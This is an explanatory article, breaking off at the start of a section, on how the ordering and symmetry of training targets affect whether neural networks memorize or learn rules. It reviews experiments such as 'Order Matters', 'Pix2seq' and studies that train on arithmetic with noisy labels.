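# How the order and symmetry of training targets affect whether a neural network memorizes or learns a rule

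## What is a target order, and how can memorization be told from learning a rule?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values using examples, each of which pairs an input with a target, the output the network should produce for that input. Many correct answers can be written in more than one way, so whoever prepares the examples has to choose among them. The prime factors of 21 can be written as "3, 7" or "7, 3". The number 1740 can be written starting from its first digit or from its last, as 0471. A route can be listed from its starting point or from its destination. The choice can affect what a network learns, even though the answer is the same.

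Equivalent targets are different written forms of the same correct answer. The target order is the order in which the parts of a target appear, and a permutation is a rearrangement of those parts. In the notation of *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (Jurewicz and Derczynski, 2021), the permutation ⟨3, 2, 1⟩ turns the sequence ⟨x₁, x₂, x₃⟩ into ⟨x₃, x₂, x₁⟩. Rearranging the parts changes a sequence but not a set, because a set consists only of its elements. A set of n elements therefore has n! equivalent targets: 2 for a pair, 120 for five elements and more than 3.6 million for ten.

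Canonicalization means choosing one of the possible orders by a fixed rule, such as sorting from smallest to largest. A researcher can instead pick an order at random once for each example and keep it (a frozen arbitrary order), or draw a new one every time the example comes up (a resampled order).

Target order is easy to confuse with two other orders. Input order is the arrangement of the question. Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015), in *Order Matters*, treat it separately from output order, and cite a translation system that gained 5.0 points on BLEU, a standard translation score, after its builders reversed the English source sentences. Example order is the sequence in which training examples arrive. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, show how to hold it fixed. They trained 27 copies of the language model GPT-2 on neuroscience papers,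 with the text running forward, backward or scrambled. Every copy received the same texts in the same sequence, and only the arrangement within each text differed.

### Producing an answer one token at a time

Target order matters most for autoregressive models, which include most language models. These models produce their output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step, the model uses the input and the tokens already produced to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one and appends it to the output.

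Training usually works differently, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that much confusion comes from conflating the two. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier tokens as input, even where it would have produced different ones. The loss, which training tries to reduce, adds up a penalty for each position, and the penalty is larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. *Controllable AI* (2026) says the method is popular because it is stable and because, with every correct prefix available in advance, a computer can process all positions in parallel. Its drawback is exposure bias, since the model never trains on the consequences of its own mistakes.

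Under this scheme, the target order determines which parts of the answer the model already has when it predicts the next one. If the answer is written as usual, 1740, the model must predict the 1 before it has any other digit, and it predicts the 0 given 1, 7 and 4. If the answer is reversed to 0471, the model predicts the 0 first and the 1 given 0, 4 and 7.

### The chain rule

In principle this should not matter. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₙ to an input x into one factor per token:

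P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For two elements there are two ways to do it, and they give the same number:

P(y₁, y₂ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) = P(y₂ | x) × P(y₁ | x, y₂)

Luo and colleagues prove the general case in a few lines. Each factor is a ratio of two joint probabilities, so its logarithm is a difference of two log probabilities. Adding these differences along the sequence cancels everything except the log probability of the complete answer, which does not depend on the order.

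Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, give an example small enough to check by hand. There are 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, each written with a two-digit result, and one of them is 3 × 4 = 12. An ideal predictor that gives a token probability p has a loss of −ln p nats on that token. Reading forward, the 3 and the 4 are each one possibility in nine, so each adds about 2.2 nats, and the result then adds nothing. Reading backward, the final 2 comes first. Twelve of the 81 products end in 2, so it adds 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve products equal 12, so the 1 adds 1.10. One of those four has 4 as its second factor, so the 4 adds 1.39, and the 3 is then certain. Both totals equal ln 81, about 4.39 nats, so reversing the order changes how the loss is divided among the tokens but not its sum.

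The argument holds only if each answer has exactly one written form under the chosen order, as is the case for digits and sorted sets. If the order varies at random, the model also has to spread its probability over the different ways of writing the same answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. They add that this concerns what a model can express and leaves open what training will find. So if two target orders give different results, the cause must be finite data, the limited computation a network does per token, or the training process. In 2015, Vinyals and colleagues similarly reasoned that any order should work for a powerful enough trainable model, but order mattered a good deal in their experiments.

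Limited computation is the easiest cause to demonstrate. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that composes the whole sentence at once could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on strings like this, built from pairs of primes below 100,000. The theoretical minimum loss was 17.64 nats per string. The model that read the primes first reached about 22, while the model that read the product first plateaued near 30, having extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime. Ordinary software factors numbers of this size instantly, but the network had too few steps per token to do the calculation.

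*Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) gives a milder example, a running total that never drops below zero. In forward order, the model can compute each entry from just the previous entry and the next input, but in reverse order it has to produce the final total first.

Finite data can produce a gap between orders even when no single step takes much computation. *Selecting Optimal Variable Order in Autoregressive Ising Models* (2026) studies binary variables that interact only in pairs. Every order gives a valid decomposition, but the conditional probabilities to be learned can involve interactions among larger groups of variables, and their complexity depends on the order.

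Reversing ordinary text has a small effect on loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 405 million parameters in both directions, and the backward model's final loss was 0.76% higher than the forward model's in English and 2.65% higher in French. Luo and colleagues argue that several earlier comparisons mishandled special tokens and tokenization, but they still found a slight forward advantage under stricter controls. Their models trained on scrambled text did far worse than the forward and backward models, although the chain rule of probability implies that the lowest achievable loss is the same for all three.

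### Three outcomes of training

A worse loss is not enough to identify what went wrong. A network trained on ten thousand sums may fail to fit them, getting many of them wrong even after training. It may fit them by memorization, storing the answers without being able to add anything else. Or it may learn the rule, a computation that also gives correct answers on new inputs, including hard cases that were rare in training. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, draw the same contrast between a rule for addition and a stored list of sums.

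Besides memorizing or learning the intended rule, a model can learn a shortcut, a simple pattern that fits most training tokens without carrying out the intended computation. In path-finding, for example, once teacher forcing has supplied the first steps of the path, a model can often find the next step by looking up a single connection, without searching for the goal.

| Outcome | Training examples | New examples of the same kind | Longer inputs | Hard cases rare in training |
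|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to fit | Many wrong | Many wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Memorization | Right | Wrong, or at chance | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shortcut | Most tokens right | Depends how often the shortcut works | Often wrong | Wrong |
| Rule learning | Right | Right | Right, if the learned computation extends | Right |

Current architectures can easily memorize data that follows no rule. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trains transformers, the design behind most language models, on random binary sequences. Large models can store such a sequence after a single presentation. A network can also memorize some answers and still learn a rule for others. Farné and colleagues analyze training sets in which a rule determines most labels and chance determines the rest. They measure errors on the random labels seen in training and errors on new inputs governed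 by the rule. With enough spare capacity, one network can keep both kinds of error low.

### Tests that separate them

Researchers most often report held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. This measure alone cannot distinguish memorization from failure to fit the training data. For example, in parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a network that has learned nothing scores about 50% on new strings, and so does one that has memorized every training string. Training accuracy is needed to distinguish them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which transformers could not fit even the training set once the strings passed a certain length. The distinction matters in practice because a bigger network may fix a failure to fit but only speed up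 memorization.

Perfect training accuracy does not show whether a network has learned a rule either. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) use "memorization" more broadly, for any network that classifies every training example correctly. They prove that, under mild conditions, for almost any source of data some such network generalizes badly, and that with enough data one can construct another that generalizes well.

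When a network generates whole samples, researchers can measure memorization by counting copies of the training data. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained image generators on 36-bit patterns divided into groups that each had to satisfy a parity rule. They checked whether each generated pattern obeyed the rule and whether it duplicated a training pattern. With 4,096 training patterns and groups of three bits, rule-following jumped from chance to nearly perfect at around step 10,000, and copying rose sharply only several hundred thousand steps later. With groups of nine or more bits, no network learned the rule within a million steps, and the accuracy that some reached by the end came from copying. If the researchers had measured only whether the output was valid, those networks would have appeared to have partly learned the rule. With groups of six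 bits, networks trained on 2,048 patterns memorized first, while those trained on about 4,000 or more had time to learn the rule.

High held-out accuracy can make a model seem to have learned a rule when it hasn't, because random test examples tend to lack the same cases as random training examples. Adding two random numbers, for instance, seldom produces a long chain of carries. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested addition on sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, where a carry passes through every digit. Models that wrote the answer starting from its leading digit could handle longer random sums but failed on long sums with these carry chains.

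Longer inputs are a useful test for a similar reason, since a table of stored answers has no entries for them. In the same study, transformers that had learned to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers continued almost perfectly to 100. Transformers trained on sequences of a single length could not do this, presumably because a shortcut fit their training data as well as the rule did. Success on longer inputs is strong evidence that a network has learned a rule, but failure is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a network can compute correctly within its trained range and still depend on position signals that are meaningless beyond it.

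The scoring method also matters. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, it will make at least one error in more than 85% of 200-token answers. A token-by-token score under teacher forcing can therefore be high even when most complete answers are wrong, which is why Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every token matches.

### Two kinds of symmetry

Equivalent targets are a symmetry of the output, because the same answer to a fixed input can be written in several ways. A task symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged or alters it in a predictable way. For example, swapping the numbers in 12 + 35 still gives 47. Jurewicz and Derczynski give the general terms for sets. A function is permutation invariant if shuffling the elements of its input never changes the output, as with a sum or a maximum. It is permutation equivariant if each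 element keeps its own label when the input is shuffled. For example, if the task is to mark the largest number in a list, the mark moves with that number when the list is rearranged.

A task can have one symmetry without the other. Sorting a list into ascending order has a task symmetry, because the starting order doesn't affect the result, but it has only one correct output. Factoring 21 has two equivalent targets but only one input, so there is nothing to swap. Addition has both symmetries, because the numbers being added can be swapped and the digits of the result can be written in either direction.

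They also call for different decisions. When targets are equivalent, we must choose which one to write or use a loss that accepts any order. A task symmetry lets us derive extra correct examples from known ones, such as 35 + 12 = 47 from 12 + 35 = 47. It can also be used to study grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is perfect.

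## Why did output order matter in the first sequence-to-sequence experiments?

By 2015, researchers were treating translation, image captioning and speech recognition as the same kind of problem, in which a network reads an input and writes an output token by token. In this sequence-to-sequence design, an encoder condenses the input into a list of numbers, and a decoder writes the output from that list. Both were usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which take in one token at a time and update an internal memory at each step. The design suits sentences, but sets, trees and tours have no obvious order, so researchers had to choose one before training a network to produce them. In *Order Matters*, Vinyals and colleagues examined how much this choice affects learning.

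Input order also affected performance. Sorting a set of points by angle before the network predicted their convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that encloses them, raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Reversing the sentence given to a parser raised its score by half a point. Most of the experiments on order, however, concerned outputs.

### Word order and parse trees

The simplest experiment used the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Vinyals and colleagues trained one LSTM on the text in natural order, one on the text reversed, and one on the text reversed within each block of three words. The block reversal turns "This is a sentence." into "a is This", then a padding symbol, the full stop and "sentence". They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 86 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice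 among 86 words.

Perplexity on held-out text was 86 in both natural and reverse order. The three-word reversal raised it to 96, or about 0.11 nats more per word. The most informative result is that training perplexity also rose by 10 points, which suggests that the model had trouble fitting the scrambled text, not that it memorized it. The comparison is imperfect because only the scrambled version needs padding, and the paper does not specify whether padding counts toward perplexity.

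Reversing each block of three words does more damage than reversing the whole sentence because full reversal keeps neighboring words next to each other. Block reversal turns "a b c d e f" into "c b a f e d", which moves the neighbors c and d five places apart. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. When they shuffled tokens by a fixed pattern within windows of three, five or ten, perplexity rose with the size of the window. Perplexity on reversed English was much closer to that on unaltered text. They attribute this to a bias in such models toward text whose statistical connections span short distances.

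The model's size probably contributed to the exact tie at 86. Papadopoulos and colleagues found their small forward advantage in sufficiently large models, and Luo and colleagues found that the gap widened as GPT-2 grew from 124 million to 774 million parameters.

A larger experiment also found that order changes how well a model fits its training text. Ford, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *The Importance of Generation Order in Language Modeling*, trained transformers on a billion-word corpus to write each sentence in two passes, leaving blanks in the first and filling them in the second. Writing function words such as "the" and "of" first gave a perplexity of 36.1 on training text and 40.2 on validation text. An arbitrary split of the vocabulary gave 39.9 and 45.4, so most of the difference was already present in training. A left-to-right model with the same number of parameters did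 slightly better than both on the validation text, with a perplexity of 39.8.

Vinyals and colleagues found a bigger effect in parsing, where the network outputs a tree that groups the words of a sentence into phrases and those into larger phrases. Depth-first order finishes a phrase and everything inside it before starting the next, while breadth-first order writes the tree level by level. Depth-first targets gave an F1 score of 89.5%, compared with 81.5% for breadth-first targets. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are right with the share of right phrases that are predicted. The true breadth-first score is probably lower, because in many cases the decoder failed to produce a valid tree.

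The depth-first figure comes from earlier work on the same parser. *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) reports 88.7 for a single model trained on 40,000 sentences, so the baseline is uncertain by about a point, which is small compared with the gap of eight. The depth-first parser produced malformed trees for only 25 of 1,700 sentences. Its attention, the mechanism that selects which input words to use, moved steadily through the sentence from left to right as it wrote the tree. Writing breadth-first would presumably require a new sweep through the sentence for every level of the tree.

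### Answers with many written forms

The experiments so far used the same ordering rule for every training answer, but Vinyals and colleagues also tested training without one. In their sorting task, the network receives n random numbers and outputs their positions from smallest to largest, so that 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 gives 2, 3, 1. If each position is paired with its rank, the pairs can appear in any of n! orders without losing information. When the training targets used all these orders at random, the network never performed as well as with a fixed order, even for n = 5. In that case, a perfectly trained network would have to spread its probability evenly over 120 correct answers. The next section calculates the resulting penalty.

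Tours and triangulations have the same problem. A round trip through 10 cities can start at any city and run in either direction, so it can be written in 20 ways. A division of a shape into four triangles can be written in 4! × 6⁴ = 31,104 ways, because the triangles can come in any order and so can the three corners of each. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) had trained networks on both tasks using fixed rules for the output order. Tours began at the first city in the input, and triangles were sorted by the coordinates of their centers, with the corners of each in increasing order. They reported only that triangulation models trained without ordering "were not as good". *Order Matters* reports that restricting the equivalent answers improved accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in every case.

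A fixed rule removes the uncertainty about which form to write, but it also selects one form, which may be easier or harder than others. The 5-point gain therefore doesn't show whether sorting triangles from left to right is a good choice or whether any fixed order would have helped as much. *Pointer Networks* left the search for a better order to future work.

### Star-shaped probability models

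The most controlled experiment used artificial data with a known structure. One variable, the head, takes a value at random. Every other variable, called a leaf, then takes a value with probabilities that depend only on the head. Vinyals and colleagues generated datasets with 10 to 50 variables, each with 10 possible values, and varied the amount of randomness and the number of training examples, from 200 to 20,000. For each dataset they trained two LSTMs for 10,000 steps, one that produced the head first and one that produced it last.

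With the head h first, the probability of k leaves breaks down simply:

P(h, x₁, …, xₖ) = P(h) × P(x₁ | h) × … × P(xₖ | h)

Each leaf requires a table with one row for each value of the head, and the other leaves can be ignored. For ten variables, 819 numbers describe the whole distribution. With the head last, the network has to predict each leaf from the earlier leaves, which are informative only because they hint at the head:

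P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σₕ P(h | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | h)

So the network has to estimate a variable it has not yet seen, revise the estimate after every leaf, and average its prediction over the variable's possible values. The same 819 numbers determine the answer, but no single prediction shows them directly. For instance, the fifth leaf can follow 10,000 combinations of earlier leaves, and a training set of 200 examples contains at most 2% of these. A network that treats each combination separately therefore learns almost nothing about the rest.

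The LSTM learned the distribution in either order when it had 20,000 examples or when the variables were nearly deterministic. The second result makes sense, because there is little to infer if every variable almost always takes the same value, and if the head almost determines the leaves, a few leaves are usually enough to identify the head. In all other cases, learning was easier with the head first.

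This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a good order can substitute for data. The network could learn the head-last order once it had enough examples, so the star differs from factoring a large number, which is hard because each token requires so much computation. *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* (2022) points out that order doesn't matter if the elements are independent given the input. In the star, the leaves are independent once the head is known, so they can come in any order after it.

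Vinyals and colleagues described these results only in words. They reported no losses and no measure of "easier", and they didn't say where between 200 and 20,000 examples the difference disappeared.

### Letting the model search for an order

If some orders are better than others, perhaps training can find them. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give the target answers the highest probability. Vinyals and colleagues proposed maximizing over the order π of each answer as well:

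θ* = arg max Σᵢ maxπ log p(Yᵢ in order π | Xᵢ; θ)

For each example i, the model scores the answer Yᵢ in every possible order, and training then strengthens whichever order scored highest.

Training fails if it simply uses whichever order the model currently assigns the highest probability. An untrained model gives some order a slightly higher probability because of its random starting parameters. Training on that order makes it more probable, so it is chosen again in the next round. The model stays with that order permanently, and the alternatives never get enough training to show whether they would have been easier.

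To remedy this, the model first trained on all orders equally for 1,000 steps. After that, the procedure drew an order at random in proportion to the probability the model assigned it, rather than always taking the most probable one, so the model still trained on less probable orders. Sampling also takes much less computation, because the model can generate an order one element at a time in a single pass, while an exact search has to evaluate all n! orders.

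The test used five-word sequences with no other context. Each word was paired with its original position, as in (This, 1), (is, 2), (a, 3), so shuffling the words lost no information. A model trained on the natural order reached a perplexity of 225, and one trained on the order 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 reached 280. When the training data mixed these two orders, the search over orders quickly settled on the natural one, and the model reached 225. When the data mixed all 120 orders, the search settled on the natural order, its reverse and small variations of them, and the model again reached 225.

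The search worked on a problem with a known answer and few enough orders to list, where it found no order better than the natural one. Vinyals and colleagues left the discovery of unknown orders for later and reported no results for the search on trees, tours or triangulations.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2019) independently tested the method on real data in *Adapting RNN Sequence Prediction Model to Multi-label Set Prediction*. They used networks to assign sets of topic labels to documents from four collections, and ran the search with and without the initial training on all orders. The scores below are F1 averaged over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

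| Documents | Fixed order, frequent labels first | Search without warm-up | Search with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot | 0.270 | 0.226 | 0.293 |
| RCV1-v2 (news) | 0.561 | 0.539 | 0.588 |
| The Guardian | 0.331 | 0.313 | 0.343 |
| AAPD (academic papers) | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.535 |

Without the warm-up, searching did worse than not searching. With it, the search beat the fixed order on all four collections, but the advantage came mostly from rare labels. When Qin and colleagues averaged F1 over documents instead, the two methods differed by no more than 0.005, and the fixed order was slightly ahead on the Guardian articles. A method that sums the probabilities of all orders, discussed later with training networks to output sets, did better than either.

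### Did any of these networks memorize?

The experiments mostly don't show why output order mattered. Language modeling is the only output experiment for which Vinyals and colleagues reported a training score, and the worse order led to a worse fit there. For parsing, a low F1 could mean that the network failed to fit breadth-first trees, or that it fit the training trees and did poorly on new ones. The small star datasets are a good place to look for memorization because 10,000 training steps on 200 examples repeat each example many times. Comparing training and held-out loss would have shown whether the head-last network memorized its examples or failed to learn even those.

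For sorting, it also matters whether the random orders were fixed or resampled during training, but this is unclear from the description. A network could memorize fixed orders, at least for a small training set, but not orders that keep changing.

*Pointer Networks* includes a test relevant to memorization. A network trained to find the convex hulls of sets of 5 to 50 points got 69.6% of them exactly right at 50 points, 50.3% at 100 and 1.3% at 500. Even at 500 points, its polygons covered 99.2% of the correct area, which *Pointer Networks* presents as an indirect sign that the network had learned more than a lookup. The argument is good, since these sets were ten times larger than any in training. But all of the targets followed one canonical order, and nobody ran the same test on a network trained with a different order, which would be needed to connect order with learning a rule.

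Vinyals and colleagues attributed the effects of output order to how an LSTM represents probabilities and to training, which can reach different solutions depending on where it starts and the path it takes. Their evidence supports the claim that order affects how easily networks learn and how many examples they need.

### Early follow-up work

Later work on sets mostly confirmed that order matters, though how much it mattered depended on the scoring. In *Does Order Matter?*, Meng, Yuan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to list the keyphrases of about 514,000 scientific papers, using six target orders. Random order gave the lowest F1 over the first ten phrases, 0.211, against 0.287 for order of appearance in the text, although they had expected it to teach the network that order is irrelevant. The network trained on random order produced 4.3 distinct phrases per paper on average, compared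 with 7.8.

A wider search through candidate outputs narrowed the gap to 0.304 for random order against 0.347 for order of appearance. Over the first five phrases, the gap reversed, with random order at 0.358 and order of appearance at 0.339. More capacity alone did not remove the ten-phrase gap, which remained after a move from a network of 13 million parameters to a transformer of 80 million.

In image labeling, *Orderless Recurrent Models for Multi-label Classification* (2019) reports that even a fixed arbitrary order of labels works better than a random order, because the network can learn to follow it and so avoid part of the loss. This suggests that some of the benefit of canonicalization comes from consistency, regardless of which order is chosen.

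In *A Sequential Set Generation Method for Predicting Set-Valued Outputs*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to do without an order. They cite *Order Matters* and argue that searching over orders quickly becomes intractable. Their method splits each set into separate training pairs, one per element, all with the same input. To produce a set, the model outputs its most probable element, penalizes elements it has already produced, and repeats until one comes up a second time. Their best version raised mean F1 from 0.430 to 0.658 on a biology dataset and from 0.455 to 0.605 on images of scenes. The baseline was a network that predicts each label separately, so these gains don't show how the method compares with using a well-chosen order.

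The main evidence that order sometimes matters little came from translation. In *An Empirical Study of Generation Order for Machine Translation*, Chan, Kiros and colleagues (2019) took a transformer that can insert words anywhere in a partial sentence and trained it to add them in orders such as shortest first or alphabetical. From English to German, the model scored between 25.9 and 27.3 BLEU when inserting one word at a time, depending on the order. Reverse alphabetical order scored 27.2, almost the same as an ordinary left-to-right transformer's 27.3. From English to Chinese, scores ranged from 31.7 to 33.5 across the orders, all below the ordinary model's 35.8.

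These models had three advantages over the LSTMs of 2015. Each word ended up in its proper place no matter when the model wrote it, and the model could use everything written so far on both sides of a gap. Training also started from random subsets of the finished sentence, so the model was trained to continue from partial outputs that its preferred order would never have produced.

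## What happens when one input has many correct targets?

Suppose a network has to list the five tags of each of 100,000 documents. Each document has 5! = 120 equivalent targets, one for each order of its tags. We can build three training sets from these documents that differ only in target order: a canonical one with the tags in alphabetical order, a frozen one with a single random order per document, and a resampled one with a new random order each time a document is used in training.

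Frozen and resampled tag orders differ only when examples repeat. During the first pass through the data, each document appears once, with its tags in one random order, so the two look the same. The table below gives the best possible results for a network that writes one tag per token, assuming the document fully determines its set of tags.

| | Canonical | Frozen arbitrary | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
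| Lowest possible training loss per example | 0 | 0 | 4.79 nats |
| Lowest possible loss on new examples | 0 | 4.79 nats | 4.79 nats |
| Order information to store per training example | None | 6.91 bits | None |

A randomly chosen order can still be canonical. If we shuffle the list of all possible tags once and write every answer in that order, the network has only one order to learn. Storing the order of 28 tags takes about 98 bits, no matter how many documents there are.

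### Averaging under squared error

The simplest case is a network that outputs all its numbers at once and trains on squared error. Suppose the correct answer is the set {0, 1}, and the targets (0, 1) and (1, 0) each come up half the time for the same input. If the network outputs (a, b), its expected loss is

½[a² + (b − 1)²] + ½[(a − 1)² + b²]

The expected loss is smallest at a = b = 0.5, where it is 0.5. A correct answer such as (0, 1) has an expected loss of 1, so training pushes the network toward a wrong answer. In general, each output moves toward the mean of the set. For the set {1, 2, 6}, the network would output (3, 3, 3).

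When the orders are frozen, a large enough network can memorize the order for each training example instead of predicting the average. The memorized orders don't help it predict the order for a new example, so on new examples the average still has the lowest expected loss.

Predicting probabilities solves only part of the problem if the network fills each position independently. With five tags in random order, the network gives every tag a probability of 1/5 at each position. Independent draws then produce five different tags only 3.8% of the time (120 of 3,125 possible sequences).

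### Why the loss stops at ln n!

An autoregressive model avoids these invalid combinations because each choice can depend on the earlier ones. With resampled orders, five tags are equally likely to come first, four remain for the second position, and so on. The lowest expected loss is therefore

ln 5 + ln 4 + ln 3 + ln 2 + ln 1 = ln 5! ≈ 4.79 nats

When a target lists n different elements in a uniformly random order, the lowest possible expected cross-entropy loss is ln n!, or 15.1 nats for ten elements. This is because the n! equally likely orders have an entropy of ln n!, and a predictor's expected loss is never lower than the entropy of what it predicts.

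This penalty appears in the sorting experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, where random orders hurt even at n = 5. The penalty alone doesn't make the answers wrong, because a model that reaches the minimum loss writes a valid set every time, in one of its 120 orders.

Having many correct targets makes some common scores misleading. Under teacher forcing, this perfect model predicts the next tag correctly with probability 1/5, then 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so its average token accuracy is only 46%. It reproduces the whole target sequence with probability 1/120. We have to compare the tags as sets, ignoring order, to see that its answers are correct.

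A real model may still do worse with resampled orders because it has more to learn. In canonical order, it is trained on five partial answers per document, starting with the empty one. In random order, the partial answer can be any of the 31 incomplete subsets of the tags. A model with little training may handle some of these badly, though the same documents now supply more varied training examples.

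### How frozen orders force memorization

With a frozen order, each training example has only one target, so the training loss can fall to zero. To get there, the network has to reproduce random choices that the input does nothing to predict. There are 120 equally likely orders per document, and identifying one of them takes

log₂ 5! ≈ 6.91 bits

For 100,000 documents, this comes to about 690,000 bits, or 86 kilobytes. The orders follow no rule, so the list cannot be shortened.

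This is the clearest way that target order can lead to memorization, because the canonical and frozen sets differ only in these random bits. Both sets contain the same documents and tags, and their targets have the same length. Most other comparisons of target order, such as depth-first against breadth-first parse trees, also change how much computation each token takes.

The network may nevertheless learn which tags belong in the set. Its loss splits into two parts:

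−ln P(sequence | x) = −ln P(set | x) − ln P(order | set, x)

A rule that connects documents to tags lowers the first part of the loss for all examples at once, including new ones. Only memorization can bring the average of the second part below 4.79 nats, and it does so one training example at a time. So when a network already gets the sets right, the amount by which its training loss falls below 4.79 nats measures how much order information it has stored. At a training loss of 2.79 nats, for example, it has stored 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per example.

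Memorizing orders can also raise the loss on new examples even when the network still predicts the right set of tags. Suppose a network gives 90% of its probability to one order of the correct tags and spreads the rest evenly over the other 119. If the order in the new target is random, the expected loss is 7.02 nats, compared with 4.79 if the network gave all 120 orders equal probability. A higher loss on new examples can therefore look like a worse grasp of the rule when only the network's confidence about order has changed.

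### Can a rule survive alongside memorized noise?

The calculation shows how much a network has to store, but not whether storing it interferes with learning the rule. Training networks on arithmetic with deliberately wrong answers offers some evidence. This is only an analogy, since a wrong sum is not a valid rearrangement of the right one, but wrong answers also add random information that a network can fit only by memorizing.

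Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used half of the 12,769 possible sums for training and replaced some of the answers with a random choice among the 112 wrong ones. Each random choice carries 6.81 bits, about as much as a random ordering of five elements.

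When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks did poorly on new sums, but their weights still contained the rule. Networks that learn modular addition tend to represent numbers as waves. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The filtered networks were almost perfect on new sums, while the removed frequencies held most of the memorized wrong answers.

This filter depends on knowing what the solution to modular addition looks like, so it wouldn't work on an arbitrary task. Selecting whole neurons, which needs less prior knowledge, recovered much less of the rule. This suggests that the same neurons were used both to compute the rule and to memorize. Once a network was large enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones, making it larger generally improved its accuracy on new sums or left it unchanged.

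At a lower noise level, a transformer needed no filter. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, and scored its prediction of the answer's first digit. By step 4,000, it gave the correct digit on nearly all the mislabeled examples, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still predicted the first digit of new sums almost perfectly.

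The model also continued to compute the right answer for sums where it had memorized a wrong one. Predictions that Du and colleagues read from an intermediate layer matched the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. In the next layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

The two studies disagree about whether networks first learn the rule or memorize the wrong labels. In Liu and Lu's networks, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. They attribute this to training on all examples at once, which can give each mislabeled example a stronger influence at the start. Du and colleagues say they do not claim that the rule always comes first, and they cite grokking as a counterexample.

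Frozen orders should be less harmful than wrong labels in one respect, because a frozen target always contains the right elements, while a wrong sum penalizes the network for following the rule. But frozen orders add random information to every example, not just 5% of them, so memorizing the orders might still take up capacity that a small network needs to learn the rule.

### When varied orders help with sets

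In one study of object detection, resampled orders beat canonical ones. The task is to draw a box around every object in an image and name its class. *Pix2seq* (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) treated this as writing a sequence, with four tokens for the corners of each box and one for the class. Its dataset, COCO, has 118,000 training images with about seven objects each, so a typical image has 7! = 5,040 equivalent targets.

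They compared six ways of ordering the objects. Five followed fixed rules: largest first, nearest to the image's top-left corner first, by class, by class with ties broken by size, and by class with ties broken by distance. The sixth used a new random order each time an image appeared. All models trained from scratch for 200 passes through the data (epochs), so the random order covered at most 4% of a typical image's possible orders. It still gave the best precision and the best recall, which is the share of real objects that the model finds.

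Chen and colleagues suggest that training on random orders lets the model recover from omissions. A model trained to write objects from largest to smallest can't go back to add a large one it skipped, but a model trained on random orders can add it at any later point. This explanation concerns mistakes made while writing an answer, not memorization. The comparison didn't include a frozen order, so it can't show whether resampling also reduced memorization.

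*Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* comes closer to comparing frozen with varied orders. Its baseline repeated each set of labels in one random order, while the alternative added two more random orders, with the same total number of training examples. In both versions, the targets began with the size of the set. The table gives F1 scores for BART, a pretrained language model. The last column uses orders that place a label early if it helps predict others, such as "joy" before the more general "pride".

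| Task | One random order | Added random orders | Added informative orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in text | 26.8 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Types of entities | 50.5 | 50.4 | 53.5 |
| News topics | 24.3 | 24.7 | 26.7 |

Adding random orders made almost no difference, while adding informative ones gained between 2.4 and 3.2 points. *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* also reports that reversing the informative orders lowered F1 by 12% on average. Training lasted only three epochs, so the model had little time to memorize frozen orders, and the extra permutations had little memorization to prevent.

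### Varied orders on repeated text

The benefits of varied orders should be easier to see when a model trains on the same data many times. This is increasingly relevant to language models because training compute is growing faster than the supply of good text.

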